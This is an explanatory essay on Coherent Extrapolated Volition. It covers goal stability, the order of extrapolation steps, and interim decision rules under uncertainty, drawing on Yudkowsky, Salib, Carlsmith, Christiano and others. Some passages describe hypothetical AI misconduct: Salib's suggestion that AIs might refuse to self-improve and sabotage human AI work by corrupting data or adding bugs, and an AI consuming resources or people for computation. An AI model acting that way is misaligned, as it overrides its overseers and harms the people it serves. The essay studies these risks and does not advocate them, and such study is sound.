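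CEV is especially vulnerable to this problem because its question contains words such as "person", "want" and "know", and the AI will probably change its account of all three as it learns more about brains. Everitt and colleagues avoid the problem by defining utility over what the agent does and perceives, a definition that keeps the same form whatever the agent comes to believe. It is hard to see how anyone could define humanity's volition in those terms.

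The programmers could point the AI at actual people instead of describing them, which would help because the same brains would still be there after the AI's model changed. But the AI would still have to know which similarities matter. Petersen makes this point about an AI that is shown one paperclip and told to make more things like it. In the same way, an AI that models a better-informed Fred has to know which features of the real Fred to keep.

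The AI could try to work out which translation the extrapolated people would prefer. But that requires a notion of what they prefer, which is one of the things it has to translate. Yudkowsky's iterative rule for defining wisdom might work here too, with the AI's old notion of preference as the starting point. The AI would have to begin while it still had that notion, which is a reason to do some extrapolation before each large change to its world model, even if the results are rough.

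### Tests on language models

These arguments concern idealised agents. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for related behaviour in OpenAI's language models. They reasoned that an AI working on a long task has to notice when a plan is failing and reconsider the aims behind it. As it gets better at this, it may also reconsider its highest aims and change any it rejects.

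To study the habit of reconsidering, the researchers gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that don't factor neatly, and told them to try factoring first. They interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether they should switch to the quadratic formula. GPT-4 became more likely to recommend switching shortly before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not. In another experiment, models had to find the best of three slot machines with average payouts of 50, 100 and 150. GPT-3.5-turbo did worst, the versions of GPT-4 had no clear ranking, and no model reliably chose the best machine.

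The experiment closest to goal preservation used the card game Dominion. The researchers asked each model which card it preferred in every pair from a set of six, and looked for cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with such preferences might pay a little for each trade and end up with the card they started with. They then showed the model a cycle and asked whether it wanted to remove it. Over 50 random sets of cards, GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4 also chose to remove a cycle every time, under all six wordings of the question, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

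Lucassen and colleagues call their results very preliminary. The models are now several generations old, and a preference between cards in a game is very different from a final goal. Even so, the result suggests a problem for CEV. Reversing any one preference in a cycle of three removes the cycle, but each choice gives a different ranking. An AI that made an inconsistent goal consistent would have to choose among such changes, and the original goal might provide no basis for the choice. If people's volitions are muddled in the sense Yudkowsky describes, the AI should be estimating how they would resolve the muddle. It could get this wrong by making its own picture of those volitions consistent too early.

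### An AI that declines to improve

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI wants to become more capable. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that it might refuse to improve itself, for the same reasons that people worry about building a superintelligence. A more capable AI might have different goals and be able to defeat the one that made it. Salib, a law professor, uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-directed system would behave.

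He imagines an AI whose makers rewarded it during training for producing paperclips, but which came to value bending metal into the right shape. It trains a more capable successor with exactly the same reward. The successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the standard of the reward, but by the first AI's standard it wastes metal that could have been bent.

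Salib gives a real example of this kind of mistake. Researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

His argument makes self-improvement harder to separate from goal replacement. Further training to increase an AI's capabilities may also change its goal unintentionally. An AI that follows CEV could copy the written definition of humanity's volition into its successor, but it couldn't be sure that the successor would care about the same thing.

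Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI gains three abilities: noticing the risk, improving itself, and aligning a more capable AI with its own goals. He considers all six possible orders and argues that the order listed here is the most likely. An AI that can do research on improving AI presumably understands enough about goals to notice the risk, and building a capable AI with the right goals is harder than building one with any goals. An AI that gained the abilities in this order would stop at roughly human level until it had solved the alignment problem for itself.

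An AI that could align its successors before it could improve itself seems more dangerous, because it would have no reason to hold back from self-improvement. But Salib argues that this order is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably be about to solve alignment themselves.

Salib presents the pause as mostly good news, since it gives people more time. But it would create a new obstacle for CEV, because the initial dynamic would stop improving at about human level, and a good extrapolation of humanity probably needs much more. The dynamic would stop out of caution about its goal, as a realistic agent should when the probability of damage is too high. Salib also suggests that AIs might stop people from building more capable systems by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. Human engineers then couldn't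 easily finish the initial dynamic's work for it.

The opposing view appears in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an article on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article argues that AIs will probably improve themselves if they can, because being smarter helps with almost any goal, but that they may not do so in ways people would like.

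Much depends on how far an AI could get with improvements that hardly threaten its goal, such as running on faster computers, copying itself or building narrow tools. Salib grants that better hardware carries relatively little risk, though he thinks a mind running at very high speed could develop new priorities. Copies might compete with the original if their goals refer to themselves, as in "maximise the metal that I bend". This is less of a worry for CEV, because every copy would be trying to work out what the same people want. If these safer improvements were enough for a decent extrapolation, the AI could postpone the riskier ones until it had a better idea of what people would think of them.

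Salib's pause might also last longest for an AI that followed CEV, while a less scrupulous competitor carried on. An AI with a simple goal could find it easier to check that its successor had kept that goal than an AI whose goal involved the minds of billions of people.

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, proposes that after each increase in its own intelligence, the AI should raise human intelligence to about the same level before improving itself further. He says this avoids the need for a goal that stays stable through repeated self-improvement. But the proposal seems to need one, because the AI would have to keep the instruction to wait for people through every change it made to itself. The proposal would also change the people whose volition CEV is meant to extrapolate.

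Salib wrote that GPT-4 did not yet appear to be very good at machine learning research. AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors, under human supervision. This differs from both an AI that rewrites its own code alone and one that refuses to. The developers decide whether to train a more capable model, so an existing model's caution would matter only if they listened to the model or if the model sabotaged the work. They also have to check that each new model still has the intended goal, which for CEV means checking that it is still trying to answer the same question about humanity when nobody yet knows the answer.

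## Does the order of steps inside the extrapolation change the result?

An AI could keep its question about humanity intact through every upgrade and still get different answers depending on the order of the steps in its extrapolation. The four idealisations in CEV are changes to a modelled person, and the AI has to make them in some order or mix them in some proportion. If the changes commute, meaning that they give the same result in any order, the AI can use whichever order is most convenient.

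Learning the same fact and doing the same reflection in a different order might leave a person with different values. In an invented example, someone gives tradition a weight of 0.6 when deciding what to do. Learning a certain fact about how the tradition began would lower the weight by 0.3, but only if it is already below 0.5, because a person more attached than that explains the fact away. Calm reflection lowers the weight by 0.2. If the person learns the fact first, it has no effect, and reflection then lowers the weight to 0.4. If the person reflects first, the weight falls to 0.4, and the fact then lowers it to 0.1.

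The AI could make the two orders agree by letting the person who ended at 0.4 consider the fact again, which would bring the weight down to 0.1. Yudkowsky's rule of repeating a step until the answer settles would do this. But people often remember how they explained a fact away. If this person still believes the explanation, hearing the fact again has no effect, and the weight stays at 0.4 however often the AI repeats the step.

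The four idealisations can be applied one at a time in 24 different orders. "Knew more" also covers a huge number of separate facts, and even ten facts can be learned in 3,628,800 orders. Most of these differences in order probably don't matter, but it is hard to tell in advance which do.

### Moods and arguments

In 2008 a reader named Marcello objected, in a comment on Yudkowsky's blog posts about metaethics, that there was no particular reason to expect an extrapolation to be coherent. He argued that a person's mood on hearing an argument, or the order in which they heard the arguments, could decide which arguments they ended up trusting. He was thinking of butterfly effects, in which a tiny difference at the start grows into a large one.

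Whether the differences grow depends on how the arguments interact. If a person's mood affects each argument separately, its effects largely cancel out over a thousand arguments. They don't cancel out if accepting one argument makes similar ones more convincing. Pólya's urn is a simple model of this process from probability theory. An urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the early draws influence that value most.

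If moral opinions develop like this, an AI that extrapolated Fred once would see his opinions settle and might conclude that it had found his volition. It would have to run the extrapolation many times, with different moods and different orders, to discover that his opinions could have settled elsewhere. Yudkowsky calls this variation in results spread, and his rule is that the AI shouldn't act where the spread is too wide. Marcello's objection therefore amounts to predicting that the spread will be wide on most questions that matter. It might be, although probably no mood would lead many people to want to become paperclips.

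The AI can average over moods without losing anything, since nobody thinks that being irritable on a particular afternoon should decide what they value. But some orders of arguments are better than others. A student, for example, should learn what a probability is before hearing an argument that depends on one. If the AI shuffled the arguments at random, many of the orders would include arguments that came before the person was ready for them.

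### Extrapolating people before or after combining them

A second person gives tradition a weight of 0.3. If both people learn the fact separately, the first person's weight stays at 0.6 and the second's falls to 0, for an average of 0.3. If they first talk until they agree on the midpoint, 0.45, and then learn the fact, both end at 0.15. So an AI that put "grown up farther together" before "knew more" would halve the weight this pair gives to tradition.

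*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* makes a case for extrapolating people before combining their views. It compares a Catholic with a hedonic utilitarian, someone who thinks that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. The best possible world for one is not the best for the other. But the paper argues that Catholicism is false and that a mind has to avoid certain simple true thoughts to keep believing it, so the two might agree once the AI had extrapolated each of them. Combining their present views would produce a compromise between two ideals, at least one of which its holder would later give up.

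A Catholic would presumably expect the utilitarian to be the one who converts. Either way, the case for extrapolating first requires only that one of them is making a mistake that more knowledge would correct. It is harder to say how many moral disagreements are like this one, and the same passage treats Catholicism as a relatively easy case.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has raised the opposite possibility, that people whose values look similar today might end up with very different ones once each person had made their values systematic and pushed them to an extreme. An AI that extrapolated everyone separately would then be trying to combine the wishes of people who no longer had much in common. It could avoid both problems by alternating between short periods of learning and conversation, but then someone has to choose how long each period lasts, and there are more possible orders to choose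 from.

### Small steps to a bad end

Marcello was worried about accidents, but a person could also go wrong through steps he chose deliberately. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines this happening to himself. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic. Armstrong 2 wants to go further, so he makes himself a perfect utilitarian towards humans and starts caring more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should count for more than animals, and extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define and includes all living things. Viruses make life hard to define too, so Armstrong 5 decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 reasons that there may be beauty in anything and values everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy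 all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Each version of Armstrong approves the next change, but Armstrong 1 is horrified by the result. Armstrong claims only that his volition could go this way. He thinks you might trust the person you want to be to do the right things, but not to want to become the right person, especially several steps later. He also doesn't count it in favor of Armstrong 7's values that they grew out of his own, because torture could make him accept almost any values, and those would have grown out of his own too.

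In the comments, Yudkowsky imagines showing the story to a young AI as an example of how CEV shouldn't work. The AI accepts the example and asks, "Identify first forbidden transition, state general rule prohibiting it?" In a continuation by the commenter cousin_it, the human admits to not being smart enough to answer and asks the AI for a little more intelligence. The AI agrees, and asks for a general rule for determining which upgrades are safe.

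Other readers did try to identify the forbidden step, but they disagreed about which it was. One chose the first, because "more altruistic" is too vague to preserve anybody's values. Another objected to Armstrong 3's equal altruism. A third said that Armstrong 4 should have looked for a better way to value different creatures, since a blurred boundary doesn't make everything on both sides equal. Someone else found Armstrong 5's decision circular, because valuing everything worthwhile just means valuing everything valuable. One reader rejected only the end of the sequence.

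The story is partly about the order of steps. Armstrong repeatedly becomes more like the person he wishes he were, and the mistakes his readers found are mostly mistakes of reasoning. The commenter who found the circular step thought that Armstrong would have noticed it if he had also become cleverer at each stage. If so, the AI should improve people's thinking before, or at least while, it lets them change their character. That would help with the circular step but perhaps not with the others, because a very intelligent Armstrong 3 could still care equally about every sentient creature without making a logical mistake.

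Armstrong wants his initial values to dominate when there is a large conflict, which suggests giving Armstrong 1 a veto. Lukas Gloor, another commenter, compared such a veto to an eighteenth-century man refusing to give black people rights because the same reasoning would lead to rights for women. Gloor argued that Armstrong 1 shouldn't vote on the conclusion until he has followed the arguments. Another proposal was to allow only two or three changes at first, and more later if the extrapolated person agreed. A limit of two would stop the process at Armstrong 3, who is a utilitarian with a soft spot for animals. But a deeply prejudiced person might need more than two changes to reach good values.

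Armstrong also suggested looking at the attractors of the process, the end points where extrapolated people stop changing. He argued that if people with very different values all arrive at a few attractors, the process has determined the outcome more than their values have. Cousin_it answered that they might have discovered an objective morality. Armstrong then imagined ten trillion starting points and a thousand attractors, which he thought would rule out objective morality and show that the process was flawed. Another reader disagreed, saying there may be far fewer satisfactory moral outlooks than people. The attractor test looks more useful for a single person. If Fred reaches one attractor when he learns first and another when he reflects first, the order must have caused the difference, because he started from the same point both times.

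### Is any idealisation privileged?

It would help if one way of idealising people were correct and the others were distortions. Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value, and asks what could make one idealisation the right one.

He thinks full information is the best candidate that doesn't depend on the person's own attitudes. It corrects ordinary mistakes, such as drinking petrol because you think it is gin. But people also have conflicts between things they value for their own sake, and they can't resolve those just by learning more facts. A person who ends up knowing everything still has to learn it in some order, and different orders may produce people with different values. In a comment on Armstrong's story, the user seed pointed out that a human brain can't hold all the knowledge in the universe, so the AI would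 have to select what the person learns. A hundred heartwarming stories might make someone care more about other people, and a hundred stories of cruelty might make them care less.

Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. She would call the change brainwashing before reading the book and insight afterwards. The order of the idealisations could determine whether she stays an altruist. If the AI first made her more the person she wishes she were, her stronger altruism might survive the book, but if "knew more" came first, she might no longer wish to be an altruist.

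The authority could instead come from the person's actual attitudes, which CEV relies on when it asks who people wish they were. Carlsmith objects that people are as conflicted about how to improve themselves as they are about everything else. Relying on these attitudes would also put people's present opinions about self-improvement beyond criticism, while leaving all their other opinions open to revision. Appealing to their idealised attitudes is circular, since somebody has to idealise them first. An idealised person's approval of the procedure that produced them gives it little support, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips might also be very grateful for the brainwashing.

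Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over a person unless the person chooses to give it some. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks extrapolation reveals what people already value. It matters less for CEV as a practical proposal, because the initial dynamic only needs to be good enough to choose something better, and Carlsmith sets aside whether a process would merely be better to defer to than one's present self.

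### What the AI could do about the order

The most cautious policy is to try every reasonable order and act only on what they all support. A commenter on Armstrong's story proposed reading "coherent" as agreement among different extrapolations of the same person as well as among different people. He was almost sure that his own extrapolations would agree on ending involuntary human death, but less sure about how they would value simpler animals. In the tradition example, both orders give tradition less weight than it has now but more than zero, so the AI could do anything that makes sense at both weights, 0.1 and 0.4.

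This policy may leave the AI with little to do. If a conclusion has a 95 per cent chance of surviving each order, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 29 per cent chance of surviving all 24. Similar orders would tend to agree, so the true figure should be higher. Somebody must also decide which orders are reasonable, and all of those orders could lead to the same mistake. Carlsmith mentions that an idea could be so infectious that it takes over every version of a person on the way to full information.

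The AI could also let people choose the order themselves, as the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" seems to suggest. If people choose as they are now, there is no regress, but the least informed version of each person makes the choice. If their extrapolated selves choose, the AI first needs an order for extrapolating them, and choosing that order raises the same problem. Yudkowsky's iterative rule could avoid this regress by starting with the order people choose today.

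The tradition example shows how iteration can fail. Suppose that anyone who gives tradition a weight of at least 0.3 prefers to learn the fact first, and anyone below that prefers to reflect first. The real person, at 0.6, chooses the fact first, ends at 0.4 and makes the same choice again. If the programmers had started with reflection, the person would have ended at 0.1 and endorsed that order instead. Both orders are stable, so the result depends on which one the programmers start with. If the preferences are reversed, the process never settles. The person at 0.6 chooses reflection first and ends at 0.1, where they ask for the fact first. The AI starts again from 0.6 and reaches 0.4, where the person asks for reflection first again. Iteration also doesn't provide a way to combine the choices of people who want different orders.

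A more relaxed answer is to accept that there are several end points and take any good one. People who defend CEV this way say that a random choice among decent futures would still be far better than most alternatives. Yudkowsky took a similar attitude to the different definitions of volition that might survive revision. But someone or something has to choose. By Yudkowsky's way of counting influence, programmers who picked freely among 24 orders would have about 4.6 bits of it. A random draw would remove that influence, but if one order in 24 led to Armstrong 7, humanity would have about a 4 per cent chance of getting him.

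Combining these policies seems better than relying on any one of them. The AI could extrapolate people in many orders, discard any end point that most of the other extrapolated people found horrifying, and choose at random from the rest. This would probably exclude Armstrong 7, unless most orders led to someone like him. The programmers would still have to write the list of orders, and if they filled it with minor variations on one order, those variations would have most of the votes.

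## May the AI act before the extrapolation is finished?

No AI could strictly follow a rule of doing nothing to the world until it has finished extrapolating people, because much of that work consists of actions. The rule might seem the safest, but extrapolating billions of people in many different orders could take a long time.

### Extrapolating people is already acting

To model Fred's mind, the AI needs data about him. Scanning his brain affects him directly, and even reading his old letters invades his privacy. The programmers could collect the data before they switch the AI on, but they would have to guess what it needs, and it would probably find gaps later.

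The AI also needs computing power. In a forum discussion of one proposal for extrapolating values, a reader worried that the AI might have to "eat the universe" to get enough. Another added that it might use up the people whose minds it was studying. A strict rule against pursuing anything else until the extrapolation is finished could make this worse. If building computers counted as part of the extrapolation, the AI would have no reason to spare anything that got in the way.

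Yudkowsky considers the possibility that even the calculations could do harm, because a model of a person detailed enough to make good predictions might itself be a person. He would forbid the AI to create such models, which might make its predictions about individuals less accurate. He also worries that the ban could bias the extrapolation, or stop the AI from predicting what people would decide about certain questions, such as which simulations are conscious. The AI has to answer that question before it starts extrapolating, although the extrapolation is supposed to help with such questions.

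Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that whether people agree can depend on what the AI can provide. Two people who each want at least one apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but may have a conflict if there is only one apple. So the AI can't always tell whether people's wishes cohere without estimating what resources it will have, and it gets resources by acting.

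The AI might also wait forever. Sarma lists a design principle from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a machine may keep learning about human values but may never become completely certain of them. If the extrapolation is finished only when the AI is certain, an AI built on this principle would never act. Meanwhile, people would die of things it could have prevented, and somebody else might build a less careful AI.

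### A goal the AI can use before computing it

The alternative is to treat the extrapolation as part of the definition of the AI's goal, so that it doesn't have to take place at any point during the AI's existence. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this kind of goal to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is exactly defined even though nobody could count the primes.

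Mathematicians can also estimate how many primes are in that range. By the prime number theorem, about one in every 8.8 × 10²⁹ of the numbers there is prime, and the estimate is accurate to roughly one part in 10³⁰. But it doesn't show whether the number of primes is odd or even. Similarly, an AI might know some things about humanity's volition very early and have no idea about others.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, gave a goal of this kind, which has these steps:

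1. Someone records what a real person perceives and does in response.
2. The definition picks out the simplest mathematical model that fits the record.
3. It places the modelled person in an imaginary environment with a powerful computer and centuries in which to think about what is good.
4. It sets the utility function *U* equal to whatever the modelled person eventually settles on.
5. The AI chooses the actions that it expects to make *U* highest.

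The AI can start acting as soon as it can draw any useful conclusions about *U*. Only the recording and the AI's actions have to actually take place. The AI never has to run the model for centuries, because it can reason about what the person would probably conclude, as mathematicians reason about primes they will never find. According to one reply in the forum discussion, the hope is that an AI as clever as its makers could reason about the result because its makers can. The AI might begin by watching people or asking them questions.

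Christiano's definition specifies the order of evaluation but not the order in time. The modelled person's verdict depends on the model and the environment, but the AI can roughly guess the verdict before it has a good model. The verdict also needn't be a complete account of human values. One reader suggested that the modelled person could instead produce a goal that would make the AI turn itself into a better AI, much as CEV's initial dynamic writes a successor.

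Christiano claims that this goal was, to his knowledge, the first precise one that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he doesn't think it solves the problem of controlling AI. The goal also relies on one person's judgement instead of humanity's.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the definition turns moral choices into technical ones. For example, the programmers might leave hunger out of the model because it makes people less charitable, but being able to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about others. The programmers also have to decide how long the modelled person thinks, and few people have strong intuitions about that. These choices matter just as much if the AI starts acting early, because a mistake in the definition would affect even its first actions.

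In a reply to the forum question *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano later said that other ideas had mostly replaced the modelling method in steps 1 and 2. He thought the more important part was extrapolating a person by finding out what they would do in a favourable environment. He recommended an indirect instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", which would lead an AI to ask people when the time came. The AI could improve many of its estimates through conversation.

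### Leake's and Ku's definitions

Tamsin Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan* describes a goal built from a hypothetical exchange, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). A real user receives a piece of data, the question, and later produces another, the answer. The mathematics then defines what the same user would have answered to a different question. The user could pass notes from one hypothetical interval to the next and so think about a problem for much longer than any real person could.

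This requires a way of finding the question and answer in a mathematical description of the world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else. The function also gives ways to find the corresponding data in other worlds and replace it. It would return garbage in most other worlds, but the hope is that the correct matches would stand out. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, believed they had filled in most of the critical details. It remains unclear how closely the mathematics has to describe our universe for the method to find the right data.

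*Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* describes June Ku's MetaEthical AI. The paper assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including every adult human brain. The AI starts by looking, for each brain, for a decision algorithm that has the same causal structure and gives the shortest description of the brain's behaviour. It then works out what the algorithm's terms refer to in the world.

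People don't always value what they would value on reflection, so Ku also defines a "rational utility function" for each brain. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes this as the utility function the brain's algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions about what to value and how to decide, without unrelated distortions. A social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's utilities, then finds something like a centre of gravity among them.

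Ku wrote the definition as a computer program and invited readers to name any function in it that nobody knows how to compute. On Ku's imaginary computer, the program could finish before the AI did anything. A real AI would have much less computing power and an incomplete model of the world, so it would have to choose between estimating and waiting.

A commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* preferred Christiano's version in one respect, because it assumes less about what morality is. The commenter also worried that many people may want to protect their moral views from further reflection because of the social games they are caught up in.

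| Proposal | What it defines | What a real AI has to estimate | When action starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's formalisation | One modelled person's verdict after long reflection | What that person would conclude | Once the AI can reason usefully about the verdict |
| Leake's QACI | The answer a user would have given to a different question | Where the question and answer are in the world, and how the answer would change | Outside the definition of the goal |
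| Ku's MetaEthical AI | A combination of people's rational utility functions | Each brain's algorithm, what its terms refer to and how it would revise its values | After the computation on an ideal computer, or on the basis of estimates in practice |

None of these definitions contains a full policy for the period when the AI's estimates are poor. *The QACI alignment plan table of contents* lists the question of how such an AI would run over time separately from the definition of its goal. More recently, *Final research agenda #3* introduced a collection of AI-written papers on ideas like CEV. In a comment included there, the AI system that was their primary author says that an important step is still unfinished, turning the mathematics into something that can "constrain an actual artificial agent under uncertainty".

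### A decision under uncertainty

Suppose the AI is considering a proposal and thinks that a finished extrapolation would answer "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. It can do something drastic, which is worth 10 if the answer is "yes" and −100 if it is "no". It can also do something milder and reversible, which is worth 4 or −1. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected values are:

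- drastic act: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12
- reversible act: 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 3
- waiting for the answer, then taking the drastic act only if it is "yes": 0.8 × 10 = 8, minus the cost of the delay

So the AI shouldn't take the drastic act yet, even though people would probably approve of it. Waiting is better than the reversible act only if the delay reduces the value of the outcome by less than 5. If the AI couldn't wait, it would need to be more than about 94 per cent sure of a "yes" to prefer the drastic act to the reversible one.

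The AI could also extrapolate people a little further without finishing. Suppose a quicker extrapolation would give the right answer nine times out of ten. If the result was "yes", the probability that the full answer is "yes" would rise to about 97 per cent, and the drastic act would become the best choice. If the result was "no", the reversible act would still be slightly better than nothing. The AI's expected value would be 5.34, compared with 3 if it acted immediately. The quicker extrapolation is therefore worthwhile if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 2.34, and finishing is worthwhile if the further delay reduces it by less than 2.66. An AI that reasoned like this would keep extrapolating for as long as the next improvement was worth the wait. If the reversible act didn't interfere with the extrapolation, the AI could do both at once.

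*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) supports this way of averaging over possible answers. It uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that any rational way of making a single decision under moral uncertainty must favour the same options as a weighted sum of the moral theories' ratings. It then extends the analysis to someone who learns between decisions.

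To use a weighted sum, someone still has to decide how the stakes under one answer compare with the stakes under the other, and people's volitions presumably bear on that too. If the numbers for "no" were on a scale five times too large, the drastic act would be worth −20 under that answer, not −100. Its expected value would then be 4, higher than the reversible act's 3.16. Waiting for the answer would still be worth 8 minus the loss from the delay, so it would be better than acting at once only if that loss were less than 4.

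In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano discusses a way to hand over such questions as well. The AI can ask how he would judge an action *a* after idealised reflection, *U*′(*a*), instead of how good a possible world *w* would be, *U*(*w*). It then chooses the action with the highest expected *U*′. The idealised judge can take into account how uncertain the AI is and how bad each mistake would be. This resembles Yudkowsky's preference for asking what people would decide. Christiano isn't sure that it is an adequate substitute, because maximising the expected value of *U*(*w*) might be a useful principle for organising a whole AI system.

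Acting on estimates is also riskier when the AI has many options. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes this objection using Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once someone tries to maximise it. The action that scores best on an approximate utility function may be bad by the correct one. Suppose 1,000 actions are all worth 0, and the AI's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking action will seem to be worth about 3.2. The AI could correct for this if it knew how large its errors were, but it might not know. Early on, it would be safer to choose from a short list of familiar actions than to search for the best one.

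The harm caused by waiting depends partly on how quickly the AI's estimates improve. Sarma argues that a rapid rise in intelligence, over minutes or days, would disrupt the world less than a slow one if the AI's goal was correct and stable, because the AI would act with more insight. An AI that could improve a rough estimate into a good one in a day could usually wait without causing much harm. If the same improvement took ten years, the delay could cause far more harm, and the AI would have a stronger reason to act on rough estimates.

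### Yudkowsky's interim rules

Yudkowsky says that when there is too much spread and muddle, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than decide by expected value. If humanity's volition as a whole turns out to be too chaotic, the attempt must fail "visibly and safely".

He doesn't say how much chaos is too much or how the AI should choose among these responses. They seem best suited to an AI still in development, with a programmer nearby and little depending on it. An AI halfway through replacing a hospital's control system can't safely suspend itself. Before starting anything, it would have to check whether stopping partway would be worse than never starting.

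The AI also needs to know why it is uncertain. It might not have calculated enough yet, in which case more calculation would help, or people's volitions might have more than one possible outcome. If the 20 per cent chance of "no" reflects decisions that people haven't made, the AI can't learn the answer by extrapolating for longer. It would have to keep both options open until people decide.

Yudkowsky also wants the AI to be quicker to accept a "no" than a "yes". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could understand. He doesn't think this is a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, though it probably is a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

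Giving a "no" more weight than a "yes" makes sense when delay does little harm, because the AI can act later if the objection turns out to be mistaken. But whether an act counts as a "yes" or a "no" can depend on how the question is worded, since releasing a vaccine may also be preventing an epidemic. If the AI blocks a vaccine because of a doubtful objection, a later correction can't help the people who died in the meantime.

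Yudkowsky moved some rules out of the core of the initial dynamic, including the preference for "no". He seems to have kept the ban on guessing, because in his answers to readers he again rejects forcing an AI to give a confident answer when its method is inadequate.

### How rough can the estimate be?

In Yudkowsky's example of an approximate result that might be good enough, the AI is 99 per cent confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing with some proposition. The 99 per cent is the AI's confidence in its estimate, and the 78 to 82 per cent is the share of people it expects would agree. An AI could therefore be almost certain that people would be evenly divided, or very unsure whether they would be nearly unanimous.

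This estimate is good enough if the AI needs 70 per cent agreement before it acts, because further precision would hardly matter. If the AI needs 80 per cent, the estimate is still too imprecise to determine whether it may act.

A population can be easier to predict than a person. If the AI could extrapolate individuals perfectly and separately, a random sample of about 2,650 people would be enough for a result as precise as Yudkowsky's. But in CEV, people's views also depend on the society they grow up in together, so the AI couldn't treat them as separate respondents in a poll.

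Yudkowsky guesses that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of humanity's decisions to humanity. The AI would look for a solution that is satisfactory across the range of things people might want, rather than the best one. He expects more agreement where the need is more obvious. He suggests that even very crude models of people alive today might predict some of the results correctly.

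But a large population doesn't cancel out errors that affect everyone's model in the same way. The AI safety researcher Alex Flint imagines a history in which people develop machine learning while still believing in astrology. They build a simulated world for the extrapolation and adjust it until the planets influence people's lives, as they believe happens in the real world. The simulated people live there for ages and end up convinced of astrology. An AI could extrapolate billions of people this way and be 99 per cent confident of a wrong result.

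Crude models may also leave out details that extrapolation needs. Flint imagines a model of himself that consists only of how often each word follows another in his tweets. No method of extrapolation could make this model wise, because it lacks whatever in Flint could become wise. He asks how anyone would know that a more detailed model contains it. A crude model might be enough to predict that people don't want to die in an epidemic, which they could confirm today, but it gives much less reason for confidence about how their values would change after fifty years of learning.

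### Reversible actions and emergencies

A cautious interim policy might allow the AI to take reversible actions at any time and drastic ones only in emergencies. The AI would have to recognise which actions are reversible and which situations are emergencies before it knows what people value.

Strictly speaking, no action is reversible. The AI can return a borrowed book, but the owner has still spent a week without it. Calling an action reversible therefore means that the AI can later restore everything that matters. Suppose it cuts down an ancient forest to make room for computers and later replants the same species. It might restore nearly everything in a century or two if only timber and wildlife matter, but it can't if the age of the trees matters too.

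The AI can partly avoid this difficulty because it doesn't need to know which view is right. Suppose it has a list of candidate utility functions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on, like those in Petersen's account of learning a goal. Let *B*ᵢ be the best future the AI could still bring about if it never took the action, as rated by *v*ᵢ. Let *A*ᵢ be the best it could still bring about after taking the action and trying to undo it. The action counts as reversible if

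*B*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ ≤ ε for every candidate *v*ᵢ,

where ε is a small loss that the programmers are willing to accept. On this test, cutting down the forest isn't reversible if even one candidate gives enough value to old trees.

The test still depends on values. If no candidate on the list gives weight to the age of trees, clearing an old forest passes. With a very long list, almost every action will fail, because it will be bad by some candidate's standards. The AI could ignore very improbable candidates or give them less weight, but then it is weighing probabilities against stakes again, and needs a way to compare losses across candidates. Some actions are especially hard to classify because they change what people want, and afterwards nobody wishes to undo them.

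Whether something is an emergency depends on both facts and values. The AI can estimate how soon an opportunity will disappear without knowing whether people would mind losing it. An asteroid on course to destroy a city is an easy case, since almost any plausible account of what people want would count it as a disaster. Ageing is a harder case, because Yudkowsky describes it as close to the opposite of what he would choose, while others think a natural lifespan gives life its structure. He might therefore count every year of waiting for a cure as an emergency, but they might consider it drastic to rush one.

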